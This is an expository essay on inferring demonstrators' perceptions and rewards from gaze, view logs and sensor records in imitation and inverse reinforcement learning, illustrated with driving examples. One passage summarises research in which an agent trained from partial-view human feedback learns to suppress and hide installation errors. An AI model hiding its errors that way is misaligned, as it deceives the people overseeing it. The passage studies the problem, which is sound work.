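# Gaze, attention and sensor records as evidence of what demonstrators perceived

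## What demonstrations leave out and what the records add

Machines can learn a task from recordings of people doing it. These recordings usually include the person's surroundings and actions, but not how much of the surroundings the person saw. For example, a driver might pass a parked van without braking while a pedestrian stands behind it. The van hides the pedestrian from her, but a sensor on the roof of her car detects him. The recording therefore shows her keeping her speed with a pedestrian a few meters away, and a machine learning from it could infer that she doesn't care about pedestrians. To avoid such mistakes, some researchers also record where people looked, which camera image they had on their screen, or which parts of a scene they thought important.

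The person in the recording is the *demonstrator* and the machine is the *learner*. A *demonstration* is one run of the task, recorded as a list of pairs (s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁) and so on, where s is the state of the world at a moment and a is the action the demonstrator took in it. *Imitation learning* means using such lists to get the learner to act as the demonstrator did. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes two main ways of doing this. In *behavior cloning*, the learner predicts the action from the state, and it can rely on something that merely accompanies the action, an error known as causal confusion. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the learner first infers a *reward*, a function that scores each step and rates the demonstrator's actions highly, and then learns to act to collect that reward.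 This takes far more computation, but the reward can guide the learner in situations that no demonstrator met, although a wrong reward can misguide it there just as easily.

Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, set out the usual Bayesian form of the inference. The learner starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward R and multiplies in one factor for every recorded action:

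P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × P(a₀ | s₀, R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × …

Each factor is the probability that someone who wanted R would take that action in that state. The weak spot is the state, s, because the driver acted on her *belief*, meaning the probabilities she gave to the different ways the world might be. She formed that belief from her *observations*, the part or version of the state that reached her senses. If b is her belief, the factors should be P(a | b, R). Her belief gave little probability to a pedestrian behind the van, so she would have kept going whether or not she was willing to stop for pedestrians. The episode should therefore barely change the learner's opinion of her.

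Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a person who sets out for a cafe that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew this will infer that they wanted a walk. If the learner instead underestimates what someone knows, an excellent plan may look irrational.

Driving data can lead to both errors because a car's sensors and a driver's senses cover different things. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) points out that a human driver has blind spots that the car's sensors do not, while a car without a microphone does not record the honk that the driver reacted to. The paper describes this difference with an observation function O, which gives the probability of each observation an agent might receive in each state. When the demonstrator's O differs from the learner's, there is an "imitation gap". In the paper's 13-by-13 maze, the demonstrator always knows where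 the goal is and walks straight to it. The learner sees only its immediate surroundings and would need to search first, but behavior cloning never learns to search because no demonstration contains any searching. When the two had the same view, full or partial, cloning quickly reached the best possible score. The learner in the maze saw less than the demonstrator, whereas in the blind-spot example the car's sensors cover more than the driver sees. Both sides can also have poor views at once, which *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) illustrates with a merging car whose sensors are partly blocked by other traffic.

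### From the view to the action

Several steps occur between a pedestrian appearing and a driver braking, and a record of one step is easy to mistake for a record of the next.

| Step | In the driver's case | What records it |
|---|---|---|
| Available in the view | Was the pedestrian visible from her seat? | A view log |
| Fixated | Did her eyes rest on him? | An eye tracker |
| Noticed | Did she register that he was there? | Nothing directly |
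| Believed | How likely did she think it that someone would step out? | Nothing directly |
| Acted on | Did she brake? | The demonstration itself |

A *view log* is a record of everything the demonstrator could have seen at each moment. It is easiest to keep when the demonstrator works through a screen. Steinhardt and Evans make this point about computer use, where one can store the exact pixels in front of a person along with every click. In *GazeAct*, Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had 20 participants steer a two-armed robot while watching one of three camera images, from the left wrist, the right wrist or a fixed point above. Participants could switch cameras at will, and the system stored the active camera with every gaze sample. If a cup was visible only from above and the operator had the left wrist camera up, the log shows that the operator couldn't see it. Nobody has such a log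 for a driver looking through a windshield, so the researcher has to work out from the geometry of the street what was hidden from view.

Even a perfect log of the present moment is little evidence of what the driver believes, because her beliefs also depend on what she saw earlier. She may have watched the pedestrian walk behind the van five seconds ago. In that case she knows someone is there even though she can't see them, and failing to slow down again looks like bad driving. The learner needs a history of what was in her view, plus some account of what she remembered of it.

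The steps do not always follow in order, either. People notice things they never fixate. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2021), in *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention*, a review of more than 175 behavioral studies, report that experienced drivers can hold their lane using peripheral vision alone. A driver can also notice a group of pedestrians at the curb out of the corner of her eye, though she can't tell them apart. Attention can shift while the eyes stay still, and an eye tracker does not record that shift. People also look straight at things and fail to notice them.

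*Human attention maps*, which mark the regions of an image that a person treated as important, are harder to place in the table because they are made in different ways. Some record fixations from an eye tracker. Others are drawn by hand, with a person marking the regions that matter for the task. The person may judge relevance at leisure with the whole image in view, so a drawing is weak evidence of what anyone saw while acting. A third kind comes from software that predicts where people would look. In *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), researchers recorded people's eye movements as they watched videos of simulated robot tasks, then used the recordings to tune a gaze-prediction model. The resulting maps may be a fine guide to what is relevant in the image. They are only indirect evidence about a demonstrator, both because they predict where a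 typical viewer would look and because the viewers weren't performing the task. Watching does differ from performing, at least in driving. Kotseruba and Tsotsos cite experiments in which people who were steering scanned the scene less, looked closer to the car and reacted to hazards 1 to 1.5 seconds later than people who watched a video.

In GazeAct, the robot's control software takes in all three camera images at once, but the operator saw only one at a time. Pani and colleagues therefore transfer each gaze point to the other two images, using the measured distance to the spot and the known camera positions, and then correct the result by matching visual details. Where the transfer is unreliable, they use the center of the image instead. This is a sensible way to teach the learner which object to attend to, but it produces gaze maps for images that were not on the operator's screen at that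 moment. A learner that treated these maps as a record of what the operator saw would be wrong about two of the three cameras, so the view log is needed to identify the image the operator was shown.

### How an eye tracker produces a gaze map

People need to move their eyes because sharp vision covers so little. The *fovea*, the part of the retina with the finest resolution, covers about 2 degrees, or roughly a meter of street at a distance of 30 meters. According to Kotseruba and Tsotsos, the whole visual field is more than 200 degrees wide and 125 high, and the periphery makes up over 95 percent of it. The eyes sample this field by alternating between *fixations*, which are pauses on one spot, and *saccades*, which are fast movements to the next. *Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning* (Saran, Thomaz and colleagues, 2019) gives typical durations of 100 to 500 milliseconds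 for a fixation and 20 to 200 for a saccade.

Most current eye trackers, according to *Enhancing precision in human neuroscience*, shine infrared light at the eye and film the pupil and the light's reflection on the cornea. The device calculates the direction of gaze from the positions of the two. It first needs *calibration*, in which the person looks at targets in known places and the software learns how the camera image relates to gaze direction. To calibrate their tracker, Saran and colleagues had people stare for a few seconds at a card with concentric circles.

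Some error always remains in gaze records. Niehorster, Nyström and colleagues (2026), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking, Part 7*, separate three kinds. Inaccuracy is the offset between the reported gaze position and the true one. Imprecision is the scatter among repeated measurements of an eye that hasn't moved. Data loss is the share of expected measurements that are missing. *Eye tracker calibration* lists manufacturers' figures for 15 trackers, with inaccuracy of 0.3 to 0.75 degrees and imprecision of 0.01 to 0.35 degrees, and warns that a laboratory may not match them. Eye-tracking glasses are less accurate, with offsets of 1.73 to 3.37 degrees in one study that Niehorster and colleagues describe. The participants sat about 1.5 meters apart, which put a partner's eyes and mouth less than 3 degrees apart, so the researchers did not try to distinguish them and counted a look anywhere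 on the face as eye contact. On the road, an offset of 2 degrees can move the recorded gaze point from a pedestrian 30 meters away to the van beside him.

How much a gaze record captures also depends on its sampling rate. GazeAct's tracker takes 300 samples a second, and the glasses that Saran and colleagues used take 50. Large studies of everyday driving often use no tracker and instead have people label the direction of gaze from video of the driver's face. Some of those cameras record only 10 frames a second, which misses many short fixations and biases the data toward long looks. Some gaze data are also lost. Saran and colleagues recruited 20 people but could use only 16 for each task, partly because the tracker would not calibrate properly on two of them. Kotseruba and Tsotsos list studies that lost between 10 and 50 percent of their gaze data. Because the causes include sun glare, glasses,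 baseball caps and the driver's own hand, a gap in the gaze record is poor evidence that the driver looked away.

The tracker records a list of times and coordinates, from which researchers extract fixations by rules that vary a good deal. The driving studies in Kotseruba and Tsotsos's review required a minimum duration of 50 to 333 milliseconds and let the gaze wander by 0.5 to 5 degrees within a single fixation. The most common minimum was 100 milliseconds, usually chosen without a stated reason. Saran and colleagues first discarded very fast movements. They then checked the colors within 100 pixels of the gaze point, assigned the look to the object whose color filled most of that circle, and counted a fixation if the gaze stayed on the object for more than 100 milliseconds. This worked because each object on their table had its own color, which is not true of objects on a street. Whether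 a driver is recorded as fixating a pedestrian can therefore depend on the settings as well as on her eye movements.

To make a *gaze map*, the researcher blurs these points into an image-sized map that is high where the person looked. Pani and colleagues place a Gaussian, a smooth bell-shaped bump, at each gaze point and combine the bumps over a short window of time. They then cut the image into patches, because their learner processes images in patches, and compute each patch's share of the total:

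Gⱼ = (sum of the map over patch j) / (sum of the map over the whole image)

Because the shares in a gaze map add up to one, the map shows what proportion of the looking each patch received, but not how much the operator looked. A patch the operator glanced at in one window can get the same share as a patch the operator studied in another, if the operator looked at nothing else in either window. The map also omits the order of looks within a window, and it gives part of the share to patches next to a fixated one whether or not the operator took anything in from them.

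### Two readings of a fixation

Papers on learning from gaze tend to give two accounts of what a fixation is evidence of, often within a few lines of each other. One is that it shows what the person *wants*, because the eyes go to the goal object. The other is that it shows what the person *knows*, because the eyes go where there is information and the person now has it. *GazeAct* says in its introduction that demonstrators often look at the objects and target regions of their task, then in the next sentence calls gaze a trace of the visual evidence behind their decisions. Both accounts can be true, but they support different inferences. The first bears on the reward R in the formula above and the second on the belief b, so a learner that mistakes evidence about one for evidence about the other will draw the wrong conclusion.

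The view that gaze shows a demonstrator's current goal has decent support in simple handling tasks. When people used their own hands to show Saran and colleagues' robot how to pour pasta from cups into bowls, their fixations matched the object of the current step at least 75 percent of the time for people with robot experience and at least 70 percent for novices. When they guided the robot's arm instead, their gaze made about twelve times as many shifts between objects in total. They also kept glancing at the gripper, even though it was not their goal, because they needed to know what it was doing.

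The idea that people use gaze to gather information comes mostly from vision research. Tatler, Hayhoe and colleagues (2011), in *Eye guidance in natural vision*, argue that during everyday tasks people look where they will learn something useful for the next action. Someone waiting for a kettle to boil looks at the switch and the water level, but when putting the kettle back, they look at the fittings on its base. However, *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (2025) draws on earlier eye-movement research to note that fixations give the place and time of a relevant cue but not which information the person extracted there.

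The two readings differ most plainly when people look at something in order to avoid it. Tatler and colleagues describe a virtual-reality experiment by Rothkopf and others in which people walked among identical-looking objects, with instructions to pick up some and avoid others. People fixated the middle of an object they meant to pick up and the edge of one they meant to avoid. In another experiment, with real walkers, people learned within a few encounters which pedestrians tended to veer into them, and looked at those pedestrians sooner and for longer. A learner that took looking time as a sign of desire would wrongly infer that they wanted to collide. In principle, a learner could tell approach from avoidance by whether people fixated the middle or the edge, but the distance between the two is small enough that an offset of 2 or 3 degrees or a heavy blur could easily hide it.

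Obstacles on the floor have a similar effect. In *Gaze when walking to grasp an object in the presence of obstacles* (2025), people entered a room to pour the contents of one cup into another, and as they came in they often looked at the floor near two small obstacles. The researchers report that they often could not tell whether a walker still far from the table was looking at the cup, which was the goal, or at the obstacle next to it, which was a hazard.

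Even when people aren't moving, they don't always look longer at what they like more. In *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value* (Sepulveda, Usher and colleagues, 2020), 31 hungry people were shown pairs of snacks. They looked longer at the snack they valued more when asked which one they would like to eat, but longer at the one they valued less when asked which one they would rather not eat. People looked longer at the snack that answered the question, so a learner that isn't given the question can infer the opposite of their actual preference.

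What people want does affect where they look, so this evidence isn't enough to reject the goal reading. Tatler and colleagues discuss a model by Sprague and others in which a simulated walker has to stay on a path, dodge obstacles and pick up litter. It can attend to only one of these tasks at a time, while its uncertainty about the other two grows. Every 300 milliseconds it looks wherever its uncertainty puts the most reward at risk. If people work at all like this, a look at an obstacle reflects both how bad a collision would be and how unsure the walker is of the obstacle's position. A long look could come from either of these being large, even if the other is small.

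Suppose the driver's eyes had rested for 300 milliseconds on the front edge of the van, where anyone crossing would first appear. The glance makes sense as a search for information, though not as a sign that the van's edge was her goal. On that reading, she thought someone might step out, checked, saw nobody and drove on, which would be evidence of her concern for pedestrians. But the record would show the same 300-millisecond glance if she had only been admiring the van's paint.

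## What a perfect record of observations would settle about the reward

Suppose a recording captured everything that reached the driver's senses as she passed the van, with no calibration error or gaps. The learner could then determine what she saw, but it might still be unable to infer how much she cares about pedestrians, because her decision to brake also depends on how likely she thought a pedestrian was before she looked.

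Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, quote Russell's original 1998 statement of the problem, which already gave the learner such a record. The learner gets measurements of an agent's behavior and sensory inputs, along with a model of the environment, and has to find the reward. Most later methods left out the sensory inputs and assumed that the agent sees the true state.

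### Imitating a driver whose view is unknown

Most driving data contain no sensory record. Researchers in *causal imitation* study whether a learner can do as well as the demonstrator without one. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, start with highway traffic filmed by drones. The footage shows the position and speed of every car but not the tail lights, which drivers react to.

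In their smallest example, every quantity is 0 or 1. Z is the recorded traffic situation, L is the tail light ahead, X is the driver's action and Y is her reward. The light is equally likely to be on or off whatever Z is. The driver chooses X = 1 when Z and L match and X = 0 when they differ, which gives her a reward of 1 every time. Someone who sees only Z would think she acts at random. A clone trained on Z alone matches her action frequencies perfectly by choosing at random, and its average reward is 0.5. A learner inferring her reward from the same data would conclude that she is indifferent between the two actions, although she always chooses the better one.

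The tail light is a *confounder*, a hidden variable that affects both the action and the outcome. Whether a confounder ruins imitation depends on how it connects to the other variables, which can be shown in a *causal diagram* with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Zhang and colleagues give a test called the *π-backdoor criterion*. It removes the arrows that leave the action, so that any remaining link between action and reward must come from shared causes. It then requires a set of variables that the learner can see and that, once held fixed, makes the action and the reward independent. If such a set exists, the learner can match the demonstrator's performance by copying how her action depends on those variables. Otherwise, the diagram can't guarantee a match. The drone example fails the test because the light affects both the driver's choice and its outcome, and nothing in the footage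 blocks that link. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) gives an example with the same problem, in which the imitator can't see the speed limit. If drivers reacted to the tail light purely out of habit and it made no difference to the outcome, the learner could safely copy from Z alone.

Recording more variables can make a learner worse at reproducing the driver's rewards. Zhang and colleagues built a second example using real drone data, in which the learner also sees whether a car on the left is braking. That car's braking depends on the tail light and the weather, and the weather also affects the reward. A learner that used only the speed of the car in front reproduced the driver's distribution of rewards almost exactly, with a total error of 0.0018. The error rose to 0.29 when the learner also used the left car's braking.

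Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, extend the criterion to tasks with many decisions in a row. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, apply it to simulated robots in mazes. In one task, an ant-shaped robot has to reach a goal while a hidden wind pushes it. The demonstrator, itself a trained program, knows which way the robot faces, while the learner gets a compass that the wind disturbs. The compass reading correlates with the demonstrator's turns during training, but not after the wind changes. Four standard methods that used the compass never reached the goal in the ant mazes. Two new methods that ignored it succeeded in 84 and 91 percent of runs in the medium-sized maze, compared with 88 percent for the demonstrator. While the wind stayed the same, the methods that used the compass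 had scored about as well as their counterparts that ignored it, so the problem could not be detected from their training scores.

The researchers had to supply the causal diagram, which is easier in a simulator they designed than on a street. Even when the diagram rules out a guarantee that a learner can match the demonstrator's performance, the learner may still happen to match it. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the demonstrator uses hidden information and gets the reward 82 percent of the time, but so would a learner that always chose action 0. The learner can discover this if it has enough data on the steps between action and reward.

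Sometimes the learner has a poor recording of what the demonstrator saw but knows how poor it is. Etesami and Geiger (2020), in *Causal Transfer for Imitation Learning and Decision Making under Sensor-shift*, show how to use that knowledge. Suppose a driver always brakes when the light ahead is on and never when it is off, and it is on half the time. A camera reports "on" for 90 percent of lit lights and 20 percent of unlit ones. In the recording, she brakes with the camera reporting "on" in 45 percent of moments, and with it reporting "off" in 5 percent. Let u be the share of moments in which the light really is on and she brakes, and v the share in which it is off and she brakes. Then

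0.9u + 0.2v = 0.45
0.1u + 0.8v = 0.05

and the only solution is u = 0.5, v = 0. The learner has recovered the driver's rule from a faulty camera. A clone that took the camera's word would have braked in 11 percent of the moments reported as "off" and failed to brake in 18 percent of those reported as "on".

This works when the camera has as many possible readings as the driver has possible observations, and the matrix of error rates is invertible. With no reading of the light, the learner has a single equation, u + v = 0.5. The driver may brake only for lit lights, only for unlit ones, or for any mixture. Etesami and Geiger's algorithm finds the extreme points of this set of solutions, but the data don't determine which solution is correct. In their simulation with a missing indicator light, they selected one by adding an assumption about how drivers respond to the light. The error of their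 approximate method is at most the information that the driver's observation carries about her action beyond what the recording carries, so it is zero if the recording fixes exactly what she saw. All of this relies on knowing the error rates, and *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that perception errors can change with a camera's calibration and with the weather.

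If hidden factors can affect the demonstrator's actions, the reward and what happens next, the data can only put bounds on a policy's average reward. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) derive such bounds in *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*. Suppose drivers braked on 80 percent of approaches to a crossing, and the average reward on those approaches was 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. A machine that braked on every approach would earn the same 0.9 on that 80 percent. Nobody knows what braking would have earned on the other 20 percent, where the drivers may have seen a reason not to brake. It could be anything from 0 to 1, so the machine's average lies between 0.72 and 0.92. Ruan and colleagues prove that under such broad confounding, no policy is guaranteed to match the demonstrator, because the demonstrator does better in some world that fits the data. They can give that guarantee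 in some cases where the hidden factor affects only the reward or only what happens next.

A complete view log would remove confounders that the driver saw and the recording missed, but not influences that neither could observe. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) builds this distinction into its method. The log helps imitation only a little, since a learner that can't see tail lights on the road can't do much with the knowledge that the driver could. Some researchers get around this by restricting the demonstrator to the learner's view. Inferring the reward, by contrast, requires the log only during learning.

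Zhang and colleagues show that when nobody records the reward, even unlimited data can't determine how well an arbitrary policy would score, although a learner may still be able to match the demonstrator. To find the driver's reward, rather than only match her driving, the learner has to work out what she believed.

### When the learner knows the driver's beliefs

Now give the learner the complete record of observations, the driver's starting beliefs and the rule by which she updates them. This is the problem that Choi and Kim solve. They describe the world as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a model in which an agent acts on a hidden state and receives only clues about it. When the agent takes action a and then observes z, its belief changes according to Bayes' rule:

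new belief in s′ ∝ O(z | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

Here b(s) is the old belief in state s, T is the probability that the world moves from s to s′, and O is the probability of observing z in s′. The learner applies this update through the recording to compute the agent's belief at every step. It then looks for rewards under which each recorded action was at least as good as the alternatives, given the agent's belief at that moment.

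In the van example, braking gives the driver a loss of d in time, whether or not a pedestrian is there. Driving on gives her a loss of C if there is a pedestrian and no loss otherwise. Let o be the odds she gives to a pedestrian before she looks, so o = 0.05 means 1 to 20. Let L be the *likelihood ratio* of what she then sees, which is how many times more probable that sight is with a pedestrian there than without. A shoe visible under the van might have an L in the hundreds, while a clear gap under the van would have an L well below 1.

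Her odds after looking are o × L, so her probability of a pedestrian is p = oL/(1 + oL). Driving on has an expected cost of pC. She brakes when this exceeds d, that is, when p > d/C. In terms of odds this is oL > d/(C − d), so she brakes when L is above the threshold

L* = d / ((C − d) × o)

If d = 1, C = 11 and o = 0.05, the threshold is 2.

A learner that knows d and o can infer a range for C from the driver's choices. If the driver kept going at L = 1.5 and braked at L = 3, C must lie between about 7.7 and 14.3. More recordings with L close to 2 would narrow the range toward 11. But several ambiguities remain however long the recording is.

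One ambiguity is *scale*. Doubling both d and C leaves L* unchanged, so the learner can find only the ratio of the two costs unless something else fixes the unit. In the extreme, a reward of zero everywhere makes every action optimal, so it fits any behavior. Choi and Kim have to rule it out by preferring rewards that make the demonstrator's actions much better than the alternatives. They also prefer rewards with few nonzero entries. These preferences give the learner a single answer, but the driver's behavior doesn't support them over other preferences.

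Another is *potential shaping*, which assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the factor by which the driver discounts later rewards. Over a whole drive the added terms cancel, except for one that depends on where she started, which she can't change. If we ignore discounting, a learner could infer that she gets a bonus for entering the street and an equal penalty for leaving it, and nothing she did would contradict this. Shaping does little harm because it doesn't change what anyone should do. Scale is also harmless unless a machine has to weigh this driver's wishes against someone else's.

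Situations the driver never met are a bigger worry, because Choi and Kim's constraints cover only the beliefs she reached. If every pedestrian in the recording was either in plain view or nowhere near, L was always far above or far below the threshold, and C could lie almost anywhere in a wide range. If she never met a cyclist, the recording contains no evidence of how she values cyclists. Choi and Kim also check fewer alternatives than strict optimality requires, because there are infinitely many policies and beliefs. When the demonstrator's policy is known outright, one of their methods compares it only with policies that differ from it by one step, at a sample of beliefs. So a reward can pass the test even though the demonstrator's policy isn't optimal for that reward.

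### Situations that look alike to the demonstrator

Even when the learner knows what a person believes, a more serious gap can remain in what it can infer about the reward. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study people who judge a machine's behavior instead of demonstrating their own. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a person picks the better of two runs by the machine, and the machine learns a reward from many such picks. Lang and colleagues assume that the person sees only part of each run, and that the learner knows exactly what the person believes after seeing that part.

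Let G be the *return*, the total reward of each possible course of events. Let B be a matrix with one row for everything the person might see, giving the probability they then assign to each course of events. The probability that they prefer view v to view w depends only on

(B·G)(v) − (B·G)(w)

which is the difference in the returns they expect. Now take any change G′ to the returns for which B·G′ = 0. Adding it to G alters no expected return, so the person would make every choice as before. The theorem in the paper is that unlimited comparisons determine G up to a constant and up to such changes, as long as some reward on states could produce them. In symbols, the leftover set is ker B ∩ im Γ, where Γ is the matrix that turns a reward into returns.

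The same ambiguity can arise with a driver who can't see, before she has to decide, whether the person behind a van is an adult or a child. Suppose she thinks a quarter of such people are children. Her braking depends on the average cost, C = 11. She might assign 11 to both, or 8 to an adult and 20 to a child, since 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 20 = 11. No recording of these encounters can show which, even if her beliefs are fully known. A machine with a roof sensor that can tell adults from children would need the two separate costs, so this ambiguity, unlike potential shaping, can change the best policy.

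In an example from Lang and colleagues, a software agent has to install a graphics card driver and then a second package, and it can suppress error messages during the second installation. A successful installation produces the same log with or without suppression, so the person's choices reveal only the average value of the two cases. If the person values that log at 10 and thinks suppression is as likely as not, the run without suppression and the run with it could be worth 10 each, or 0 and 20 respectively. An agent that learned the second pair of values would hide its errors, even with a correct model of what the person saw and believed.

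The gap doesn't exist in another example, where the agent can choose a wordy log or a silent one. There the feedback determines the return, because no reward on states could produce the change in return that the person's view would hide. Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated person in four settings. Learning that took the person's limited view into account found the best policy in three of them, while learning that ignored it found the best policy in none. The researchers put one of the three successes down to luck, because their theory predicted a remaining ambiguity there.

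They also prove two results that are encouraging for anyone with an imperfect record. If the gap is absent, small errors in the assumed belief matrix cause only small errors in the inferred return. The second result is that the return can be inferred without any record of what the person saw, provided that their view is only noisy, the learner could invert the noise, and the person reasons by Bayes' rule and rules nothing out in advance. The invertibility condition is close to Etesami and Geiger's condition on the faulty camera. The second result doesn't help much with the pedestrian, because a van hides things more thoroughly than noise does.

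### Known observations, unknown prior

A learner with a view log will usually not know the driver's prior, because she formed her expectations about vans and pedestrians long before the recording began. Suppose the learner has a perfect record of the driver's observations, knows that braking lowers her reward by d = 1, and has found that she brakes whenever L is above 2. At least two very different drivers would brake at that threshold.

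| | Prior odds o | Cost C | Threshold when d = 1 | Threshold when d = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Optimist | 0.05 | 11 | 2 | 3.16 |

The pessimist expects a pedestrian behind one van in three and thinks driving on when one is there is twice as bad as braking. The optimist expects a pedestrian behind one van in 21 and thinks driving on is then eleven times as bad as braking. They make the same decision at every value of L, so more recordings of the same kind would not help the learner tell them apart. Any combination in which (C − 1) × o = 0.5 would fit equally well.

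If the machine will drive on the same streets as the driver, with the same expectations, it can copy the driver's threshold. The ambiguity matters when it drives somewhere else. Suppose it works outside a school where the odds of a hidden pedestrian are known to be 0.5. It should brake when L is above 2 if it has the pessimist's costs, but when L is above 0.2 if it has the optimist's. The lower threshold means braking unless the evidence is at least five to one against a pedestrian.

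Changing how often pedestrians appear doesn't separate the two drivers if both revise their odds by the same factor. Doubling the odds, for example, lowers both thresholds from 2 to 1. To separate the drivers, the experimenter has to change the costs. Suppose a driving simulator adds a penalty of 0.5 for each stop, which the driver weighs on the same scale as the original cost. The pessimist's threshold rises to 1.5/(0.5 × 0.5) = 6, because the cost of braking is now close to the harm it prevents. The optimist's rises to 1.5/(9.5 × 0.05), or about 3.16. If L is 4, the optimist brakes and the pessimist doesn't.

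The reason is easier to see if we turn the formula upside down:

1/L* = oC × (1/d) − o

The values of 1/L* lie on a straight line when plotted against 1/d. Two known braking costs give two points, which determine the line. The intercept gives o, and the slope divided by o gives C.

If the learner doesn't know d, two cost levels are not enough to determine d, o and C, even when it knows the size of the increase. A driver with d = 0.5, o = 1/6 and C = 2 has the same thresholds as the pessimist at two levels: 2 at the original cost, and 6 when braking costs an extra 0.5. A third level separates them, because at an extra 0.75 the pessimist's threshold is 14 and the other driver's is 10. In general, three thresholds at three known increases determine d, o and C, and the known increases also fix the reward's scale, which had been left open.

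So far the drivers have switched cleanly from driving on to braking, which real people don't do. The usual assumption in reward learning is that mistakes become rarer as they become more costly. One version of it, in the units used here, is

P(brake) = 1 / (1 + e^−(pC − d))

Under this rule the pessimist and the optimist still both brake half the time at L = 2, but at L = 20 the pessimist brakes 69 percent of the time and the optimist 99 percent. A learner that assumed the rule could therefore tell them apart without changing any costs. I put little weight on this, because the difference comes entirely from the assumed pattern of mistakes. If the pessimist were a careful driver who rarely makes mistakes, the learner could take her for someone who cares more. Lang and colleagues use the same kind of rule and say outright that it is false in practice.

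Changing the costs works only if the driver's prior stays the same and the learner assigns the right L to each view. The right L is that of the evidence she took in. Suppose the view log shows a faint shadow under the van with an L of 4, and the optimist drives on because she didn't notice it. If a learner has the correct prior for her but assumes she used everything in view, it will infer that C is below 6, when C is actually 11. The same trade-offs arise in models that fit beliefs and rewards together from behavior.

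### When people choose what to attend to

Drivers also decide where to look and how carefully, depending on the stakes. Economists have long worried about this. *Measuring and Modeling Attention* (Caplin, 2016) discusses a 1960 paper in which Block and Marschak gave two reasons why a person might choose sometimes one object and sometimes another: the person may have trouble perceiving the differences, or may see them perfectly well and find the objects almost equally desirable. If someone takes an orange when an apple was also on offer, ordinary choice data don't show whether they prefer oranges or didn't notice the apple.

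Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, ask which patterns of apparent mistakes are consistent with gathering costly information optimally. Their data are how often a person takes each action in each true state of the world, so the researcher doesn't need to know what the person saw. If the person uses attention well, each action must be the best one given what they know at the time. They also must not be able to do better overall by swapping how they attend to one decision with how they attend to another.

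Even the requirement about single actions limits what the driver's reward can be. Suppose pedestrians stand behind 5 percent of vans, and she brakes for 80 percent of the vans that hide one and 10 percent of those that don't. Then a pedestrian is present in about 30 percent of the cases where she brakes and about 1.2 percent of those where she drives on. With d = 1, braking makes sense only if C is at least 3.4, and driving on makes sense only if C is at most 86.5. This range is wide, but calculating it takes only data from the car's sensors and brake pedal, with no record of her view. The calculation assumes that her prior matches the true 5 percent, and the learner didn't know whether this was true of the pessimist or the optimist.

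The driver in this example misses one pedestrian in five. She may not care much about them, or she may find it hard to watch every van while also steering. In the model Caplin sets out, the researcher knows the payoff of every action in every state, and Caplin and Dean then show how far choices reveal the cost of information. A learner trying to find the reward doesn't have those payoffs, so it needs something else to distinguish indifference from difficulty in paying attention.

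Chosen attention also complicates the experiment with braking costs. When those costs rise, a driver may study the van for longer before she decides, or stop looking because she is unlikely to brake anyway. The threshold formula still holds for her final decision if the learner has a record of the evidence she took in, but a learner with only a view log can mistake a change in how carefully she looked for a change in her threshold. Gaze data can help by showing that she looked at the van for longer or stopped looking at it. Caplin mentions direct measurements of belief, decision times and patterns of search as other data that could help separate attention from preference.

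### Which assumptions a record can supply

| Result | What the learner must know or assume | What a view log or gaze record adds |
|---|---|---|
| Causal imitation (Zhang and colleagues) | A correct causal diagram | Which variables could have influenced the action, but not which ones affect the reward |
| Correction for faulty sensors (Etesami and Geiger) | How the recording relates to what the demonstrator saw | A log of the exact view removes most of the need for correction |
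| Reward inference over beliefs (Choi and Kim) | How the world works, the starting belief, Bayesian updating, optimal action | The observations, if the demonstrator noticed what was in view |
| Braking thresholds | Known changes in cost, a stable prior, the right L for each view | What there was to see, and some evidence of whether she looked |
| Feedback from a partial view (Lang and colleagues) | The full belief matrix and the pattern of mistakes | What the person could see, but not what they concluded from it |
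| Costly attention (Caplin and Dean) | The payoffs, the prior and the true state each time | Where the person searched for information |

A view log can rule out that a demonstrator saw something, while a gaze record can only make it more or less likely. If the driver's eyes stayed far from the shadow under the van, the learner should take seriously the possibility that she got no information from it, which would make its L equal to 1. If she fixated the shadow, the learner should lean toward an L of 4.

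Neither record contains the prior, but a long enough view log would give some evidence of it. Suppose the log covers a year and shows that she passed 200 vans and saw someone step out from behind 10 of them. Odds of 10 to 190, or about 0.05, would then be a reasonable estimate of the odds she expects, and would favor the optimist's costs over the pessimist's. The accuracy of that estimate still depends on how she learned from those encounters. If one of the ten ended in a near miss, she may now expect a pedestrian behind a third of vans.

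## Imitation experiments with gaze in games and simulated driving

Most experiments with gaze test only whether a learner acts better when it has the gaze record, and don't examine the demonstrator's reward. Researchers train one learner on recorded images and actions and another on the same data plus the gaze, then compare their scores. The tasks are usually old Atari video games or simulated driving, where the software computes the score and can store what was on the person's screen.

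Causal confusion is the main reason to expect gaze to help. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a car that has a brake light indicator on its dashboard. If the camera's view includes the dashboard, the indicator is on in every image taken while the driver is braking. A clone can then predict the recorded actions very well by braking whenever the indicator is on. When the clone drives the car, the indicator stays off until the clone brakes, so the clone may never brake. A driver about to stop mostly looks at the traffic light, so a gaze record could point the learner to that part of the image.

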